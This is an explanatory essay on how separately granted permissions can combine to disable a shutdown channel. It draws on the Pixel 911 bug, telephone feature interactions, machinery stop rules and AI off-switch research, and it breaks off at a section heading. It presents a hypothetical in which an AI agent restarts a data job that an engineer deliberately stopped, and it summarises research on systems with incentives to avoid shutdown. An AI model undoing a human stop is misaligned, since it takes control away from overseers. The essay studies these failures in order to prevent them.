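# How separately granted permissions can combine to disable a shutdown channel

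## Off-switches, permissions and a failed emergency call

Anyone who runs software that acts on its own needs a way to see what it is doing and a way to stop it. The software needs permissions to read data or carry out actions. It usually gets these one at a time from different people, each of whom checks only the request they receive. Even if every permission passes its check, the combination can leave the operator with a stop button that doesn't work. Telephone engineers call this general kind of failure feature interaction, and have studied it since the 1980s, when services that worked well alone turned out to work badly together on the same line. The same problem can affect the off-switches of AI agents, which work through other software with little supervision. A small, well-documented example comes from an ordinary mobile phone.

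### The Pixel 3 and Microsoft Teams

On 26 November 2021 a Reddit user, KitchenPicture5849, described trying to call 911 for a grandmother who appeared to be having a stroke. The phone, a Google Pixel 3 running Android 11 on the Verizon network, "got stuck immediately after one ring", according to the post, as quoted in Android Authority's *Weird Pixel 911 calling bug caused by Microsoft Teams* (2021). The caller could only click through apps while an emergency call seemed to run in the background. The phone also announced that it had sent the caller's location to emergency services, but Digital Trends reported that it had not. The caller eventually got through on the grandmother's landline, according to Killian's *Android And Microsoft Teams Bug Can Block Emergency 911 Calls*. The user later reproduced the failure, and Android Police reported that neither the phone's log nor Verizon's showed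 any call to 911.

About two weeks after the post, Google replied on Reddit that the failure was caused by an "unintended interaction between the Microsoft Teams app and the underlying Android operating system". Teams is Microsoft's program for workplace calls and messages. Google had reproduced the fault only on phones that had Teams installed with nobody signed in to it. BetaNews' *Interaction between Android and Microsoft Teams is preventing some users calling 911* printed Google's statement almost in full.

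An office app could interfere with an emergency call because of how Android routes calls. Android Developers' *TelecomManager*, a page of Google's documentation for app writers, describes a central switchboard that connects the apps able to carry calls with the app that shows the dialling screen. To connect to the switchboard, an app that carries calls registers a "phone account", which Android Developers' *PhoneAccount* defines as a distinct method of placing or receiving a call. A SIM card has one, and an internet calling app can add its own. Each account has an identifier, and a newly registered account overwrites any existing account with the same identifier or, if there is none, is added to the list.

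Teams made the list grow by creating a new account every time a user started the app "cold", meaning from scratch rather than from the background, as Engadget's *Microsoft fixed a Teams bug that prevented 911 calls on Android* explained. The reason is fairly clear from the remedy described in Windows Central's *Microsoft Teams no longer blocks 911 calls on Android phones*, which is for Teams to generate its identifier once, store it, and read it back at later starts. Without a stored identifier, new registrations never matched old ones, so duplicates accumulated where users were unlikely to notice them.

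The duplicate accounts did no visible harm until someone dialled an emergency number. Android then gathered the phone accounts that might carry the call and sorted them by preference. *CVE-2021-39659* (lzxzl, 2023) sets out the sorting code line by line. The code compares two accounts on several points in turn, ending with the name of the app package, the account's label and a "hash code", a whole number computed from the account's contents. For accounts from different apps, the comparison stops at the package name, but duplicates from one app share both package name and label, so the comparison continues to the hash code.

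The defect was in that last step, where the code decided which of two hash codes was smaller by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This part of Android is written in Java, which stores these numbers in 32 bits, so they must lie between −2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647. A difference outside that range wraps round to the other end and comes out with the wrong sign. Suppose three accounts have the hash codes A = −2,000,000,000, B = 0 and C = 1,000,000,000. A minus B is negative, so A goes before B, and B minus C is negative, so B goes before C. A minus C should be −3,000,000,000, but Java returns 1,294,967,296. That positive result puts C before A, so no ordering can satisfy all three comparisons.

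Java's sorting routine can raise an exception when it runs into contradictions of this sort. An exception is an error signal that halts a piece of code unless other code catches it, and here none did. *CVE-2021-39659* (2022), the defect's entry in the CVE Program's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, names the sorting function and gives the cause as an "unhandled exception" that could prevent access to emergency calling "in rare instances". That rarity fits the mechanism, because the failure required duplicates with unlucky hash codes, and each cold start of Teams added another chance of getting them.

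### Two defects, several repairs

Microsoft's statement of 10 December, reproduced in Endicott's *Microsoft Teams app blocks 911 calls on Android, Google issues guidance* (2021), promised a Teams update to "avoid triggering the underlying Android operating system issue". This wording implied that the fault was in Android and that Teams had only triggered it. Google's help page, *Critical update required for your phone*, warned users that they might have a version of Teams that "could unintentionally prevent emergency calling". Both companies used the phrase "unintended interaction", each in a sentence that suggested the bug was in the other's software.

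Microsoft and Google each released a repair. Microsoft's update, out by 13 December, dealt with the duplicates. Android's repair, part of the January 2022 update, changed a single line. Sharma's *Fix sorting issue during emergency call attempt* replaced the subtraction with a standard comparison that cannot overflow. Droid Life's *Pixel 3 Gets Surprise Update to Fix Emergency Call Bug* (2022) noted that Google also sent the repair to the Pixel 3, whose regular software support had already ended. Either repair would have protected this caller, but only Android's also protected people from other apps with the same fault. Windows Central noted that other apps could have contained a similar bug.

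In the purest form of feature interaction, which is defined later, each part meets its own requirement and the trouble exists only in the combination. In this case, both parts were faulty, and each fault could have been found separately. Sharma's change came with a unit test, which exercises one piece of code by itself. A test like that could have exposed the overflow years earlier on a phone that had never had Teams installed. Microsoft could have found its fault by starting the app twice and counting the registrations. Neither fault caused a noticeable symptom without the other. Teams with forty stale registrations still made Teams calls, and a phone with one account per app still dialled 911.

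Two further changes to Android relate more directly to permissions. In *Filter self managed phone accounts out when finding emergency accts*, Gunn removed "self-managed" accounts, which belong to apps that run their own call screens, from the list of candidates for an emergency call. Gunn states that Android will never place an emergency call over such an account, yet Android had still included them when sorting the candidates. Gunn does not mention Teams, but the change helps answer a question Endicott found Reddit users asking about how a third-party app could affect such a basic function. Part of the answer is that Android let accounts it could never use for an emergency call into the code that emergency calls depend on.

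The other change, Stuart's *limit TelecomManager#registerPhoneAccount to 10*, capped the number of phone accounts an app may register. Stuart remarked that most apps should need only one or two. The new code replaced an old programmer's note about whether there should be a limit. Before the cap, Android checked at each registration whether the app held the right permission for its calling service, but did not check how many accounts the app had already registered.

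It is hard to say how often the failure occurred. Google knew of one user report, but other failures may have gone unreported, since people in an emergency have more urgent concerns and nothing on the screen would have pointed to Teams. Killian recalled that many people first suspected Android or the Pixel itself. Sources also differ on which Android versions were affected. Google's first statement covered Android 10 and above, the vulnerability record lists versions 10 to 12, and the help page's warning applies to version 8 and higher. Pixel phones have had other problems with emergency calls since then, up to October 2025, and SlashGear's *This Google Pixel Bug Could Leave You Hanging In An Emergency* treats the whole series as one bug. The later failures are best left out of the count, because the SlashGear article offers no evidence that they came from the sorting code, and Android Authority's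 *Another Pixel, another 911 failure* (2025) calls the Pixel 10's garbled emergency calls technically different.

An emergency call is like an off-switch in that people use it rarely, so a fault can go unnoticed for months, and when they do use it they have little time to work out what has gone wrong. In this case the screen also misleadingly showed a call and a message about a shared location, although nothing had left the handset. A shutdown channel, the whole path from noticing a problem to stopping the system and keeping it stopped, can fail unnoticed in the same way.

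### Features and permissions

A feature is a unit of behaviour that someone adds to a base system, usually after building and testing it separately from other features. Call forwarding is a feature of a telephone network. On the phone, Teams' ability to place calls is a feature that Microsoft added to a system Google had built.

A permission, or grant, gives a person, a program or an agent the right to perform a kind of action. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* describes how Android, a widely used system, sorts permissions by the harm each could do. "Runtime" permissions, such as access to the microphone, require the user's consent in a pop-up box. When the user installs an app, the phone automatically grants its "normal" permissions, which Google judges to present "very little risk" to the user's privacy and to the operation of other apps. The permission that lets an app manage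 its own calls is a normal one, according to the e Foundation's copy of Android's source code.

That grading is sensible for the permission taken alone, since an app that shows its own call screen is harmless. But it does not cover how the permission might interact with a sorting routine that cannot handle duplicates, or with another permission in a different app. The same documentation warns developers that when they include a library, a ready-made package of someone else's code, they "also inherit its permission requirements". An app can therefore request permissions that its own developers never needed.

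A feature does something, while a permission only allows something to happen. This difference matters less once a system can choose which of its permissions to use, because each new permission then widens the range of things it may do, even if nobody wrote a feature to do them.

### AI agents and how they collect permissions

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps with little human input. The model by itself only produces output such as text. A surrounding program makes it an agent by giving it a task and a list of tools, which are functions it can call to do things like search files, send a message or restart a server. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. This can go on for hours. A skill is a packaged set of instructions and tools added to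 an agent. It resembles the library in Android's warning because it is often written by someone other than the people who run the agent.

An agent's abilities therefore depend on grants kept in several places. It may have accounts, with rights set by an administrator, and access tokens, which are strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password and that often cover only certain actions. It also has a list of tools, which may be in a settings file that a developer maintains. Finally, it has written instructions, which, unlike the other grants, no technical control enforces. Instructions add no rights, but they can change what the agent does with the rights it has, and a review that lists every account and token will miss them.

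Suppose a company uses an agent to look after the programs that process its data overnight. In January an administrator gives the agent an account that can restart any of these jobs, expecting staff to tell it when to do so. The administrator checks the request and finds it reasonable because a restart deletes nothing. In June a manager, tired of finding half-finished reports in the morning, adds a line to the agent's instructions that says "If a job stops overnight, get it going again." The manager checks this too. Most of the company's agents can only send messages, so to follow this line they would have to wake an engineer.

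In September a job starts corrupting records, and the engineer on duty stops it. The agent sees that the job has stopped and restarts it. Nobody has broken a rule, and the agent is not trying to resist anyone. The engineer's stop does not last because the agent now has both the right to restart jobs, which was harmless while a person decided when to use it, and the instruction, which was harmless for an agent that could only send messages.

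Real agents may hold dozens of such grants, and the people who approved them may have since changed jobs. Makers can also update a tool without renaming it, so even an accurate record of approvals can go out of date. Each approver may have honestly checked the one thing they were asked about, but finding each grant safe on its own doesn't show that the grants are safe together.

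## What a feature interaction is

Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999) dates telephone features to the 1960s, when computers began to control the switches that connect calls and companies could add services by adding software. Accounts differ on when engineers recognised that one added service could spoil another. *About Feature Interaction*, a page on Zave's website, gives the early 1980s, while Bredereke's *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (2002) gives the end of that decade. In July 1989, Bowen and colleagues at Bellcore, a research company that served the regional American telephone companies, presented *The Feature Interaction Problem in Telecommunications Systems* in London. Workshops on the subject began in 1992. Keck and Kuehn's 1998 survey, *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, describes the problem as a major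 obstacle to new services.

### Two features and their requirements

Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature interaction*, give a short formal definition. Let F₁ and F₂ be two features, and let φ₁ and φ₂ be the requirements that their designers wrote for them. The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ⊕ means "running together with" and ∧ means "and". The features interact if

F₁ ⊨ φ₁ and F₂ ⊨ φ₂, but F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊭ φ₁ ∧ φ₂.

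Two features interact when each meets its own requirement when it runs without the other, but the two together fail to meet at least one of those requirements. Meeting a requirement means behaving as required in every situation that can arise, so a single situation in which the combination fails is enough for an interaction.

*Feature interaction* (Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh, 2008) adds that a feature meets its requirement only if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold, and that features interfere with each other through something they share. In one example, a burglar camera and a television timer in a house use the same video recorder. If the timer is recording the seven o'clock news when a burglar arrives at half past, the camera cannot record the burglar.

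A telephone line can be shared in the same way. Suppose a subscriber has call waiting, which plays a tone during a conversation so that the subscriber can switch to a new caller, and forwarding when busy, which sends new callers to another number. Each works well alone. But if both are active and a second call arrives during a conversation, call waiting requires the network to play the tone and let the subscriber answer, while forwarding requires it to send the call elsewhere. Better programming can't help, because the two requirements contradict each other whenever the line is busy, so someone has to weaken one of them.

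Calder and colleagues' other example involves three subscribers, A, B and C. A's line has outgoing call screening, which blocks calls to a list of numbers that includes C's. B forwards calls to C when busy. A dials B, who is already on the phone. The screening software lets the call through because B's number isn't on the list. B's forwarding then sends the call to C, so A reaches a number that the screening should have blocked. If the network cut the call off instead, B's forwarding would fail. Calder and colleagues note that such cases are hard to detect because the features may act at different stages of a call and in different parts of the network.

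Bredereke describes a household version, in which parents use screening to restrict a teenager's calls. The teenager gets around this by forwarding the home line to a blocked number and then dialling the home number. The network could apply forwarding before screening to prevent this, but that causes a different failure. Suppose a subscriber who has blocked all long-distance calls goes to stay with a friend in a neighbouring town and forwards calls there. The screening now blocks every incoming call, because each would continue as a long-distance one.

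The problem in both orders comes from the notion of a "called" number. Before forwarding existed, the number someone dialled was always the number they reached, so the designers of screening didn't need to choose between them. With forwarding, the two could differ, which changed what the screening check meant without changing its code. Bredereke's remedy is to define screening in terms of the new, wider notion of a called user.

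### Bugs, dependences and wanted combinations

The definition assumes that each feature works correctly on its own, which distinguishes an interaction from a bug. If a feature fails its own requirement by itself, its maker has a bug to fix regardless of what else is on the system. By this standard, the Pixel's failed emergency call resulted from two bugs in combination. It was an interaction only in Keck and Kuehn's looser sense, in which a combination of services behaves differently from what one would expect of each service alone. The stricter sense is more useful to a reviewer because it covers only failures that testing each part separately can't expose, since each part is correct.

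A dependence is one feature's need for another. In *A Case Study on Feature-Aware Verification*, Boxleitner (2011) built an e-mail system in which the features that encrypt messages and verify signatures need another feature to manage the keys. They don't satisfy their requirements in isolation, so the definition doesn't apply. Nhlabatsi and colleagues leave dependence out of their classification for this reason, although an earlier list that they adapted had included it. This is a choice about terminology, and reviewers still need to look for dependences, because a stop button that needs the company's login service won't work when that service is down.

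Some interactions are deliberate. Zave considers a phone line with several features for handling calls that arrive when it is busy, and a rule that only the feature with the highest priority acts. If forwarding outranks voice mail, voice mail does not answer, even though its description requires it to. This counts as an interaction under the formula, but the designers intended it, and the rule lets them add new busy-line features without rewriting the old ones. Other features help each other without breaking any requirement. For example, a doctor phoning a patient from home can show the number of the medical role instead of the home number, and when the patient calls back, another feature routes the call to wherever the doctor is.

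In another of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, temporarily working at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should go on to Carol's phone. But if Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, her calls should stop at Bob's phone, because Carol is Bob's secretary, not Alice's. The forwarding settings are identical in both situations, so a program with access only to the settings can't determine which result the people want.

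### Causes

*A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1993) sorts known interactions by cause. IN stands for Intelligent Network, a standard way of adding services to telephone switches. Bredereke's slides, *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*, list the paper's twelve causes in three groups.

Five of the causes are designers' assumptions that a later feature makes untrue. These assumptions concern what a number refers to, what data will be available, which organisation runs the line, who controls the call and what a signal means. Two more causes are limits of the equipment, because telephones can send only a few different signals and the parts of the network can exchange only certain information. The remaining five arise in any system whose parts run in different places. Features may compete for a resource, exist in several personalised copies,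 act at unlucky moments, be spread over several machines, or carry out in several steps something that should happen all at once.

In one interaction from Bredereke's slides, a protective limit contributes to the failure. A pizza chain advertises one number for a whole region, and the telephone switch looks up the nearest branch in a database. Outgoing call screening also needs a look-up, to fetch the list of blocked numbers. Some switches allow only one look-up per call, to guard against endless loops, so a household with call screening on such a switch can't order a pizza through the advertised number.

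Zave lists eight common causes. They overlap with those of Cameron and colleagues but relate more closely to what users and designers are trying to do. Zave doesn't match each cause to an example, but telephone cases that fit are easy to find.

| Cause in Zave's list | A telephone case that fits |
|---|---|
| One feature makes an exception to a more general one | A subscriber wants one caller's calls forwarded, but a "quiet time" feature disconnects that caller first |
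| The parties have conflicting goals | One subscriber wants to see callers' numbers and another wants to hide theirs |
| Several treatments exist for one condition | Call waiting, forwarding and voice mail all respond to a busy line |
| One feature fills a role and another refers to that role | A sales line picks Bob, whose phone is off, and his personal voice mail answers instead of another salesperson |
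| People use a two-party protocol for more parties | Carol adds Alice to a call but hears no ringing, because the network treats the ringing signal as an error during a conversation |
| The technology changes | Call waiting puts the whole call on hold, which also interrupts the picture on a video call |
| Features compete for a shared resource | Two people's automatic callers each try to claim both phones at the same moment, fail, and try again together |
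| One signal has several meanings | The "#" key gives a command to voice mail but ends the call on a calling card |

Zave expected internet telephony to ease only the last of these causes, because it allows more kinds of signal. The others don't depend on the old telephone network, which is one reason to look for them in other software.

Nhlabatsi and colleagues also classify interactions by how one feature affects another. In a "bypass", one feature changes the shared surroundings so that another's starting conditions no longer hold, and the event that should trigger the second feature has no effect. The type also covers features that start but can't finish. In their example, a house has a power manager that keeps consumption within a monthly limit by switching off any appliance that draws power faster than average. When a burglar sets off the alarm's motorised siren, the power manager cuts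 it off. Both devices work as designed, and the owner may not notice the problem until there is a burglary.

Nhlabatsi and colleagues treat such interactions as security weaknesses, because an attacker may be able to cause the situation in which one feature undoes another. For example, if a car locks its doors against thieves and unlocks them after a crash, a thief can get in by faking a crash. Nhlabatsi and colleagues conclude that engineers can detect interactions involving security with the same methods they use for other interactions, although the consequences differ. They also found that the methods then used to find security weaknesses didn't explicitly consider the effects of combining components.

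One example of a feature interaction requires three features. A caller hides her number. The person she calls has automatic recall, which rings back the last caller without revealing the number, and an itemised bill that lists every number dialled from his line. When he uses automatic recall, her number appears on his bill. No two of these features would have exposed a hidden number, so a reviewer checking every pair would have missed the problem. Calder and Miller (2003), in *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email*, cite evidence that three-feature interactions that don't also show up in a pair are extremely rare.

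### Griffeth's count

Griffeth, who worked at Bellcore and co-wrote the 1989 paper, counted the interactions among eight common telephone features in *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (1996). The features were 911, three-way calling, call waiting, call pick-up, automatic recall, forwarding when busy, caller number display and rejection of chosen callers. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 (71%) had specified interactions. Some pairs had more than one, so there were 37 interactions in total.

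A specified interaction is one that engineers have described in writing, often with a rule for what should happen. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), from Bell Labs, gives an example. Automatic callback, which completes a call once a busy line becomes free, may not start if the busy person has call waiting, unless another caller is already waiting. The 37 interactions were therefore known cases, and engineers had presumably settled many of them. The count is weak evidence of how often telephones failed, but it does show that most pairs of these eight features needed someone to think about them together.

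The count could be too low for the same eight features, since it leaves out interactions that nobody had specified and any that need three features. It may also be unrepresentative, because engineers have had most reason to study common features. Griffeth gives no breakdown by pair, so it isn't clear how many interactions involved 911. Evidence from other kinds of software was also thin. Years later, Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues wrote in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* that researchers still knew too little about which interactions occur in real systems.

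Even a much lower rate would mean a lot of work in a larger system. Bredereke's slides list 38 features in the first version of the Intelligent Network standard, which make 703 pairs. If one pair in ten needed a decision, engineers would have to find about 70 pairs and then make a decision on each.

A rule that settles an interaction can also confuse users. Griffeth points out that a brief press on the telephone's hook can mean four things, depending on which features are active, and that the network often avoids the ambiguity by disabling one feature while another is in use. Users have to memorize such rules, and they may not be able to tell what the system is doing. Griffeth's home phone often rang after someone had hung up, and whoever answered heard the menu of the household's voice mail, which had been on hold throughout another call.

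### Hall's e-mail loop

In each of the harmful telephone cases above, at least one feature fails its requirement. Hall, a telephone industry researcher, found that e-mail features can interact badly even when every requirement holds. Nhlabatsi and colleagues retell his example with a university group address that forwards each message to all postgraduate students. One student is on holiday with an automatic reply switched on. When someone writes to the group, the automatic reply goes to the group address instead of the original sender. The group address sends it to every member, including the absent student, whose mailbox replies again, and so on without end. If two students are away, each message draws two replies, so the number doubles with every round and reaches 1,024 after ten.

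The automatic reply must answer every message that arrives while the owner is away, and the group address must deliver every message sent to it to every member. Both requirements hold in every round of the loop, so F₁ ⊕ F₂ satisfies φ₁ ∧ φ₂. By the definition there is no interaction, even though the students' mailboxes are filling up.

Loops like this were a practical problem. *Problems with automatic ("answering machine") mail responders*, a message from 1985, describes two people who had both set up automatic replies. One wrote to congratulate the other on the idea and then went on holiday, and the two programs answered each other until one of the computers ran out of disk space. The computers exchanged mail only once every few hours, which at least slowed the loop.

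One could object that the definition is fine and the automatic reply had a bad requirement. A better requirement would be to reply only once to each person, as in Calder and Miller's model of the feature. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), an internet standard, has similar rules. A program must not blindly answer every message. It should not answer messages marked as automatic, or send the same absence notice to the same person more than once in several days, with seven days as the recommended default. It may ignore mail from mailing lists.

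These rules work, but Moore gives the prevention of mail loops as one reason for them, and loops are a property of the whole mail system. Someone designing an automatic reply for one absent person and one correspondent would have little reason to think of loops. Fixing one feature also doesn't prevent loops in others. Zave describes an office number that forwards calls to a service that locates the employee. When the employee is in the office, the service forwards the call back to the office number, creating a loop.

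What is missing is a requirement for the system as a whole, such as "no message may set off an endless chain of further messages". Call it ψ. A group address satisfies ψ if no member has an automatic reply, and so does a single automatic reply to a human correspondent. Together they don't. The check on a combination should therefore be whether

F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ ψ.

Nhlabatsi and colleagues call for such a check against a "third requirement", in addition to the ordinary check. Atlee's *Feature Modularity* (2014) likewise lists the violation of a "global correctness property" as a kind of interaction. Zave agrees that breaking a well-established global principle is always bad, but adds that telecommunications has few such principles. That is a practical difficulty because the formula doesn't supply ψ, so someone has to think of it and write it down before anyone can check a combination against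 it.

"People can still stop it" is often a requirement that nobody writes down. In the earlier example of the company's overnight jobs, the administrator required that the agent be able to restart any job, and the manager required that a job that stopped overnight get going again. The agent met both requirements when it restarted the job that an engineer had stopped. But it broke one that neither of them had written: a job that an engineer stops stays stopped until an authorised person restarts it. The administrator was thinking about restarts and the manager about late reports, so neither had a reason to write it.

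The ordinary definition of a feature interaction is enough when stopping the system is a feature with a written requirement, as emergency calling is on a telephone. A combination of permissions that prevents stopping then violates that requirement. But if people only assume they can stop the system, an approver can't check a new permission against that assumption until someone writes it down.

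## What a shutdown channel is and what counts as defeating it

A requirement such as "people can still stop it" is too vague to check. A reviewer needs to know where stopping begins, where it ends and how long it may take. A stop button does nothing until someone has a reason to press it, and pressing it achieves little if the system starts again a minute later. A shutdown channel therefore has five links:

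1. Someone or something notices the problem.
2. A person or an automatic rule decides to stop the system.
3. The stop signal travels to the system.
4. The system acts on the signal.
5. The system stays stopped until an authorised person restarts it.

The channel works only if all five links hold in the same situation. It counts as defeated if at least one link would fail in a foreseeable situation where the system ought to stop, even if that situation hasn't happened yet.

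### How each link fails

A broken warning can hide a problem. If the bulb in a car's oil warning light has burnt out, the dashboard looks the same whether the oil pressure is low or normal. Many cars briefly light all their warning lamps at start-up so the driver can spot a dead one.

Someone may see the problem and still not decide to stop. Suppose a bakery worker notices that a conveyor belt is fraying. Stopping it would leave a full batch to burn in the oven, so the worker goes to look for a supervisor, and meanwhile nobody presses the working stop button. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard usually called ISO 13850, requires designers to build an emergency stop so that the person deciding whether to use it doesn't need to consider the effects.

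Something can block or delay the signal. A crane operator may carry a wireless control unit with a stop button on it, and if the unit is off or has lost its connection, pressing the button does nothing. One remedy is a button that lights up red only while it is active. In *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), IFA, a German institute for workplace safety, says manufacturers should monitor for a falsely lit button as strictly as they monitor the stop function itself. If the monitoring finds a fault in the light, the machine should make an emergency stop.

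The system can also ignore a signal that arrives. Many cars with a push-button ignition don't respond to a brief press while the car is moving, so that an accidental press can't switch off the engine. A driver whose accelerator has stuck may tap the button, get no response and not know to hold it down.

Finally, someone or something can undo the stop. Suppose a carpenter stops a table saw by cutting the power to the workshop, but leaves the saw's own switch on. When a colleague restores the power to get the lights back, the blade starts spinning. A latch prevents this by storing the stopped state until an authorised person clears it. A simple example is a switch that drops to "off" whenever the power fails.

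### Why testing the button is not enough

In the earlier example of the overnight jobs, an engineer could test the stop command one afternoon and find nothing wrong. The job would stop within a second and still be stopped an hour later. The agent would leave it alone because its instruction covers only jobs that stop overnight. The test doesn't cover noticing or deciding, because the engineer already knew when to send the command. It covers the other three links, but only at a time of day when the agent wouldn't interfere, so repeating the test in the afternoon wouldn't reveal the problem.

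In ISO's vocabulary, an emergency stop "device" is the control that a person operates, such as a button. The "equipment" is all the parts of the control system that carry out the stop, and the "function" is the job they do together. A test of the device alone shows only that it can send a signal. The European Commission's guide to machinery law says that a failure in the parts that carry out the stop is liable to create a hazard when someone next needs the function.

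If each of the five links works 95% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works only 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%. But failures caused by combinations of permissions aren't random. The overnight agent will restart a stopped job every night, so a reviewer should ask in which situations each link fails, as well as how often.

### The rules for machines

European Union machinery law covers much of this chain. *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as the Machinery Directive, applies until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces it. Some notices still give the date as 14 January, which the EU corrected in July 2023. Sellers may continue to sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the Directive before the change.

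The regulation has no section on shutdown channels, but its rules fit the five links fairly well.

| Link | What the regulation requires of manufacturers |
|---|---|
| Notice | Self-driving machines must, where relevant, alert a remote supervisor to dangers that need the supervisor to step in |
| Decide | People must be able to identify and reach the emergency stop quickly, and use controls without hesitation |
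| Signal | The emergency stop must work at all times, in every operating mode |
| Act | The emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks, and must also stop linked equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running |
| Stay stopped | The stop command must last until someone releases the device, and releasing it must permit a restart without causing one |

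Emergency stops must also back up other safeguards, not replace them, so a manufacturer can't leave a blade unguarded just because the machine has an emergency stop. The Directive already contains the rules on operating modes, release and back-up. Both the Directive and the regulation exempt some machines, including those on which an emergency stop wouldn't lessen the risk.

ISO 13850 is stricter in requiring the emergency stop to override every other function in every mode, without impairing other protection such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Until a person deliberately resets the stop, no start command may affect the operations it halted. An agent permitted to send start commands therefore could not use them to undo the stop.

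An ordinary stop gives less protection. Under the regulation, a machine in automatic mode may restart itself after a stoppage if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. That is sensible for a machine that pauses when it runs out of material. The overnight agent restarted data jobs in much the same way, and the engineer had only an ordinary stop to use. There was no record that the agent should leave this stoppage alone.

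Under the Directive, a machine with wireless controls must stop automatically when it no longer receives correct signals. The regulation replaces this with a general rule that a failed connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, which leaves the manufacturer to work out whether stopping is the safe response. Remote-controlled mobile machines must still stop automatically if they don't detect a validation signal within a set time.

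Another new rule lets the supervisor of a self-driving machine stop it, start it or move it to safety remotely, but only while the supervisor can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or indirectly. This condition makes sense for starting the machine, but read literally, it also takes away the remote stop if the supervisor's camera fails. A further rule says the machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. That may close the gap, but only if losing the camera image counts as losing the supervisory function.

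How a machine stops also matters. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

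Cutting the power immediately isn't always safest. ISO notes that a magnetic chuck, which grips a piece of metal while a machine works on it, may need to keep running during an emergency stop. But a machine that still has power can move again if it receives another command. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable when there is danger, but category 2 is not. The current edition of the standard dates from 2016 and was amended in 2021, according to the catalogue of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026). A seventh edition is in preparation.

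These rules don't bind the makers of an agent that only restarts data jobs, because machinery in the legal sense must have at least one moving part. The rules are still useful as a list of what engineers have learned to specify.

### Four neighbouring problems

A single permission can be enough to defeat a shutdown channel. For example, an agent might have the right to delete the program that delivers stop commands. A reviewer who reads that request has enough information to refuse it. A role such as "administrator" is harder to classify as a single permission or a combination, because it is one grant on a form but may contain hundreds of rights. A reasonable test is whether the approver could have recognised the danger from the request alone.

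Components also wear out and break. The European Commission's guide suggests several protections, including reliable parts, regular checks, automatic monitoring and duplicates, so that one fault doesn't disable the function. Using different designs for the duplicates helps prevent a single cause from disabling both. These protections wouldn't help the engineer with the overnight jobs, because every component there is working as designed. A second stop button would stop the job, and the agent would restart it again.

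Sabotage requires someone who means to disable the stop. The regulation also requires manufacturers to design control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. An attacker may well exploit a combination of permissions that arose by accident, so removing the combination protects against both sabotage and accidental disabling. Investigators who look for a culprit when there was no attacker will find only people who did their jobs.

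Much of the research on AI off-switches concerns systems with an incentive to avoid being stopped. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues ask what goals would make a capable AI system shut down when its operators press a button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. None of the proposals they examined met all their conditions. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when a robot would choose to leave its switch in human hands. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. It doesn't know the value u of its action to the human, and being off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(u, 0), which is at least as much as either alternative. For example, if u is equally likely to be +10 or −10, acting at once is worth 0 on average and waiting is worth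 5. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain of u, and waiting can be worse if the human makes enough mistakes.

Both papers are about what a system would choose to do, but a shutdown channel can also fail without any such choice. A cellar pump with a float switch has no goals, yet it starts whenever the water rises, even if someone has stopped it to clear the blades. The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows what the robot proposes and that the switch works. A robot with the right incentives would still be hard to stop if its warnings went to an unread mailbox or if another program restarted it. Bad incentives and a faulty channel can make each other worse, since a system with a reason to avoid being stopped could use any combination of permissions that lets it do so.

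### A stop that comes too late

A stop can pass through all five links and still come too late to prevent harm. A circular saw's blade, for example, can still injure someone as it slows down after the motor loses power. The regulation therefore requires woodworking machines to have an automatic brake that stops the tool quickly enough if someone could touch it as it runs down. It also requires movable guards to stay locked until the danger has passed on any machine where an operator could otherwise reach the danger zone before then.

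Whether a late stop counts as a defeated channel depends on the deadline. Let t₁, t₂, t₃ and t₄ be the times needed to notice the problem, decide, deliver the signal and bring the system to a halt. If harm occurs at a time D after the problem begins, the channel works only if

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ ≤ D.

Harm often accumulates over time. An agent that sends ten wrong messages a second will have sent 600 after a minute, but stopping it then still prevents the next 600. In such cases, the operator has to choose D by deciding how many wrong messages are tolerable. Unless the written requirement includes a deadline, nobody can say whether a slow stop has met it.

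Delays from separately approved features can also add up. Suppose an agent must stop within 45 seconds of a stop command. One team adds a confirmation step that takes up to 20 seconds, to prevent accidental stops. Another team lets the agent finish the record it is writing, which takes up to 40 seconds, to avoid corrupting files. Each feature alone meets the limit, but together they can take 60 seconds. This feature interaction defeats the channel even though the agent always stops eventually.

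## Cases where separate approvals disabled a stop or a check

The agent that restarts stopped jobs is an invented example, but inquiries into real accidents describe similar combinations, often with the reasons for each decision. Three such accidents are the fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018, and the blowout of the Macondo oil well in 2010. In each, people removed or weakened several protections, and most of these decisions made some sense on their own. Ordinary mistakes and poor management also contributed to all three, so none is a pure example of feature interaction.

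### Two permits for one pump

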